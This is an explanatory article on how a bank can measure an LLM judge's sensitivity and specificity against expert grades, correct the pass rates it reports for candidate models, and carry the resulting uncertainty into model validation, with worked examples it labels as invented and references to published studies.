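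## Checking a judge against experts and correcting its scores

A bank that can't train its own judge can still use expert grades to estimate how often an existing judge passes bad answers and fails good ones. The bank then uses these error rates to correct the pass rate it reports for each candidate model. The correction applies to the overall rate and can't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

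### Choosing and grading the sample

Suppose two candidate models, Alpha and Beta, each write 1,120 loan recommendations, and the judge passes 70% of each model's answers. The bank picks 120 from each model for its credit experts to grade.

The bank should draw the answers for experts to grade at random within groups defined by length and subject, so that short answers and unusual types of loan appear in their usual proportions. A group of 15 short answers is enough to show that the judge fails nearly all of them, but too small to calculate a separate correction. If the bank includes extra answers from a rare group, it has to give each answer from that group less weight in the totals.

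The experts should use the judge's rubric and evidence, but they shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. These are the invented results:

| Expert verdict | Judge's verdict | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | 72 | 54 |
| Good | Fail (false fail) | 8 | 6 |
| Bad | Pass (false pass) | 12 | 30 |
| Bad | Fail | 28 | 30 |

Sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge passes, is 90% for both models. Specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails, is 70% for Alpha (28 of 40) but only 50% for Beta (30 of 60), perhaps because Beta's mistakes are more fluent.

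Having the experts grade equal numbers of answers the judge passed and failed would give them more of the scarcer failures to check, but it would overstate how many bad answers the judge catches. With 60 of each from Alpha, the judge would appear to catch about 84% of bad answers instead of 70%, because the sample would contain too many of the ones it caught. The bank would have to weight the passed and failed answers 7 to 3 to correct this.

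### Correcting the pass rate

The judge's passes consist of good answers that it recognised and bad answers that it missed. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the observed pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\text{corrected pass rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

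The judge gave Alpha and Beta the same score, 70%. The corrected score is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 66.7% for Alpha and (0.7 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 50% for Beta.

The bank would not have found the gap from a single agreement figure. Across both models, the judge agrees with the experts on 184 of 240 answers (77%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. If the bank pooled the two samples, it would estimate a specificity of 58% and correct both models' scores to 58.3%, so the models would still be tied.

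Real judges can be much more lopsided. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of correct feedback but caught less than 25% of incorrect feedback. If 90% of answers are good, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% agrees with experts 89% of the time while missing three-quarters of the bad answers.

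### Carrying the uncertainty through

The formula dates from 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges and add a confidence interval. Without small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{q_1+q_0-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\, q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\, q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

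Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of answers that the experts graded good and bad. Grading more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the expert grades. Dividing by $q_1+q_0-1$, known as Youden's J, magnifies all three terms when the judge is weak. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often.

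In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 expert grades, intervals based on the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues then tested the method on public votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six candidate models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

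The bank could also ignore the judge and report the experts' pass rate from the 120 graded answers. Or it could use prediction-powered inference, which starts from the experts' rate and uses the judge to adjust it. If the judge passes a larger share of answers in the expert sample than in the rest, the sample was probably a little better than average, so the method lowers the estimate. The table applies each approach to the invented case, with 95% margins in percentage points.

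| Method | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 70.0% ± 3 | 70.0% ± 3 |
| Correction formula | 66.7% ± 12 | 50.0% ± 20 |
| Experts alone | 66.7% ± 8 | 50.0% ± 9 |
| Experts, adjusted using the judge | 66.7% ± 7 | 50.0% ± 8 |

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest margin of error but gives the wrong answer. Surprisingly, the correction formula does worse than the experts' 240 grades alone, which are enough to distinguish the models. The formula's margin of error for the gap between the models is about 23 points, which is too wide to tell them apart.

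Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's scores gives a more precise result than using the same number of expert grades directly on test answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task.

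They also say that about 200 expert grades can produce an interval less than 10 points wide. In their example, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and passes 30% of answers. It would pass 30% even if every answer were bad, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. At Alpha's 70% pass rate, the same formula requires about 540 grades for an interval that narrow.

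### Reusing old expert grades

The correction formula is more useful when the bank has no new expert grades. Suppose the judge passes 76% of Alpha's recommendations next quarter. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the corrected rate is (0.76 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 76.7%. Adjusting last quarter's expert rate would give only about 70%, because that method assumes the old sample is still typical. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the correction formula was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased when the share of good answers differed between the expert sample and the test.

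The assumption about error rates can easily fail, though, for example if a new version of Alpha makes mistakes that are harder to spot. If the judge now catches only half of Alpha's bad answers, the same 76% corresponds to a true rate of 65%, slightly worse than last quarter. A change in the typical length of the recommendations could also alter the error rates. A few dozen new expert grades each quarter would at least reveal a large change in those rates.

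### Sharing one correction between two models

To save money, the bank might measure the judge's errors on Beta's answers and use the same correction for Alpha. The corrected gap between the models is then simply

$$\frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

Since J is between 0 and 1 for any useful judge, a shared correction makes the observed gap larger but can't break a tie or reverse a wrong ranking.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a general test with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points. The last column uses separate expert-style samples for each model and PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference.

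| Subject | Judge | True gap | Judge alone | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both judges scored Qwen higher. The shared correction widened Qwen's apparent lead from 12.7 points to 33.0 with Mistral Large as judge, and from 11.5 to 21.8 with Gemma 4 31B. The corrected confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong ranking. One judge was a Gemma model, so bias towards models from a judge's own family can't explain the result.

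Checking J separately for each model would have given a warning in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. In mathematics the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still turned a near-tie into a clear win for Qwen. PPI++ did much better in mathematics but exaggerated Gemma's lead in biology. No correction can recover much when the judge barely separates good answers from bad ones.

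Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. In the invented case, J is 0.6 for Alpha and 0.4 for Beta. The bank has a separate sample for each model, so it should use both samples.

All of these formulas are for pass-or-fail verdicts. If the judge gives scores out of 10, the simplest correction is to subtract the judge's score from the experts' score for each sampled answer, then add the average difference to the judge's overall average. If the judge's average for Alpha is 7.2 and the experts score the sampled answers 0.4 points lower than the judge on average, the corrected average is 6.8.

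### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Some statistics from educational testing are meant to measure reliability without expert grades. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows why a bank shouldn't use these statistics to assess its judge. In this September 2026 study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each of 210 short science answers against ten criteria. The answers were built from prepared sentences, so the correct verdicts were known.

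One of the statistics, KR-20, measures whether answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of criteria, $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers' total scores. The formula doesn't compare the judge's verdicts with the correct ones, so KR-20 doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, which is the value a perfect judge would get.

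That near-equality was partly luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered the judge's figure to about 0.47, but this judge's errors clustered within answers, which raised it again. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A bank could therefore raise its KR-20 by adding some very poor loan memos to the test.

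Two other statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, are easy to mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. The judge made the right decision on 90% to 96% of answers at pass marks from four to seven criteria. The dependability index, which depends on how far scores lie from the pass mark, was 0.52 to 0.74 for the judge and only 0.54 to 0.68 for a perfect judge. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer's result reflects how it would do on a wider range of criteria. At a pass mark of five, it was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for a perfect judge.

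These figures are useful for deciding whether a rubric has enough criteria. The study recommends assessing the judge by reporting false passes and false fails for each criterion. Claude Haiku 4.5 was lenient, accepting 10.4% of missing points and rejecting only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so the rubric's author can start by rewriting those five.

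Counting the judge's 30 unreadable outputs as rejections lowers its accuracy from 92.8% to 85.2% at a pass mark of five. A bank needs to decide in advance what happens to a memo when the judge's output can't be read.

### Google's auditing guidance

Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

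- Grade the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric.
- Compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
- Use separate judges for separate criteria, and run at least two different models on the same output.

The second part addresses the problem of a lenient judge grading mostly good answers. The judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity had 89% raw agreement but a kappa of only about 0.25. Norman and colleagues make the same criticism of raw agreement. But kappa is a single number that doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict, and the correction formula can't use it. A bank following this guidance should also record the two error rates for each candidate model.

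Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice when evaluations are getting worse, without immediate human review. This works only for errors that the models don't share. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* recommends having experts mark 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail and explain why, which helps the team find where the judge and the experts differ. That is a sensible sample size for improving a prompt but too small for correcting a pass rate. If 10 of 40 answers are bad and the judge catches seven, its specificity (the share of all bad answers it would catch) could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

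The documentation also suggests a faster method, in which a language model writes the first labels and reasons and experts check them. But an expert who has read a persuasive reason for passing a memo may overlook a flaw in the memo. This would make the judge look more accurate than it is, especially if the labels came from the same model as the judge. The bank can use this method to collect examples for the prompt and keep blind grades for measuring errors.

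### Judges in a bank's model validation

Banks normally have a validation team review a model before using it. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (July 2026), Payzun and colleagues argue that this review should cover the whole application, including its data, design, performance, governance and computer systems. Judge scores contribute mainly to the performance part. A judge that reads only the final memo can't detect whether the system took the exporter's accounts from the wrong year's file or ignored a rule about who may see them.

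They advise institutions to define correct, incomplete and unsafe answers for each use before choosing a metric. The review then ends in approval, conditional approval or rejection. If the bank had required 80% good recommendations, both Alpha and Beta would have failed, even allowing for the margins of error in the adjusted expert estimate.

An average can also hide a rare but serious failure, so Payzun and colleagues want reports to include the worst cases and results by category. Suppose 10 of Alpha's 12 false passes are memos that overlook dependence on a single buyer. The bank could check for that separately and send every such loan to a credit officer, which would probably help more than a better estimate of the overall rate.

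The bank can also use the expert sample to estimate how often an answer that the judge passes is good. Of the answers that the judge passed, the experts approved 72 of 84 from Alpha (86%) but only 54 of 84 from Beta (64%). Among 1,000 new recommendations from Beta, the judge would pass about 700, and experts would reject about 250 of those, so the bank can't let this judge approve Beta's memos alone.

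Payzun and colleagues recommend repeating tests on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios after any change of model, prompt or document search. They also suggest rotating judges so that developers don't tune a system to one judge. This conflicts somewhat with their advice to keep the judge's version fixed, because each new judge has its own error rates. A bank could use one fixed judge for its reported figures and others for occasional checks. The paper doesn't test whether banks that follow its recommendations catch more failures.

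### When experts disagree

The correction treats the expert verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that experts either agree or settle their differences by a rule fixed in advance. If the experts make mistakes, those mistakes affect the corrected result. Suppose 80% of answers are good and a perfect judge passes exactly those, but experts mislabel one answer in ten at random. The formula would then lower the judge's accurate pass rate of 80% to 74%, the rate at which the experts pass answers.

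At least two experts should therefore grade part of the sample independently. Some disagreements come from oversights, such as a missed footnote about the June cancellation, and a short discussion can resolve them. Others come from an unclear rubric. The bank should then rewrite the rubric and have both the experts and the judge regrade the affected answers.

Some disagreements will remain because both views are reasonable. Suppose two experts both pass 70 of Alpha's 120 answers, both fail 30 and split on the other 20. Alpha's pass rate in the sample is 58% if both experts must pass an answer and 75% if one is enough, and the bank should report both rates. If Alpha beats Beta both ways, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice of model. A majority vote would give a single figure but hide how much the result depends on who graded the answers.

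### When outcomes arrive years later

Loan outcomes are a slow and noisy alternative to expert opinion. Suppose loans with sound memos default 2% of the time and loans with unsound memos 4%. The bank would need about 1,100 loans of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also never learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

In the meantime, experts who don't know what happened afterwards can grade whether a memo was sound given the information available on its date. The bank can check some predictions sooner than default, because it will know within months whether the exporter's large buyer cancelled in June and whether the credit insurance was in place.

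The bank can use later outcomes only if it keeps each memo, the evidence behind it, the expert and judge grades, and the versions of the model and prompt. After several years, it can take loans of similar risk and compare default rates between those whose memos got high grades and those whose memos got low ones. If the experts' grades predict losses and the judge's don't, the judge is missing something that matters. If neither set does, the bank should re-examine its rubric, although a recession that hit every exporter could also have hidden the difference.
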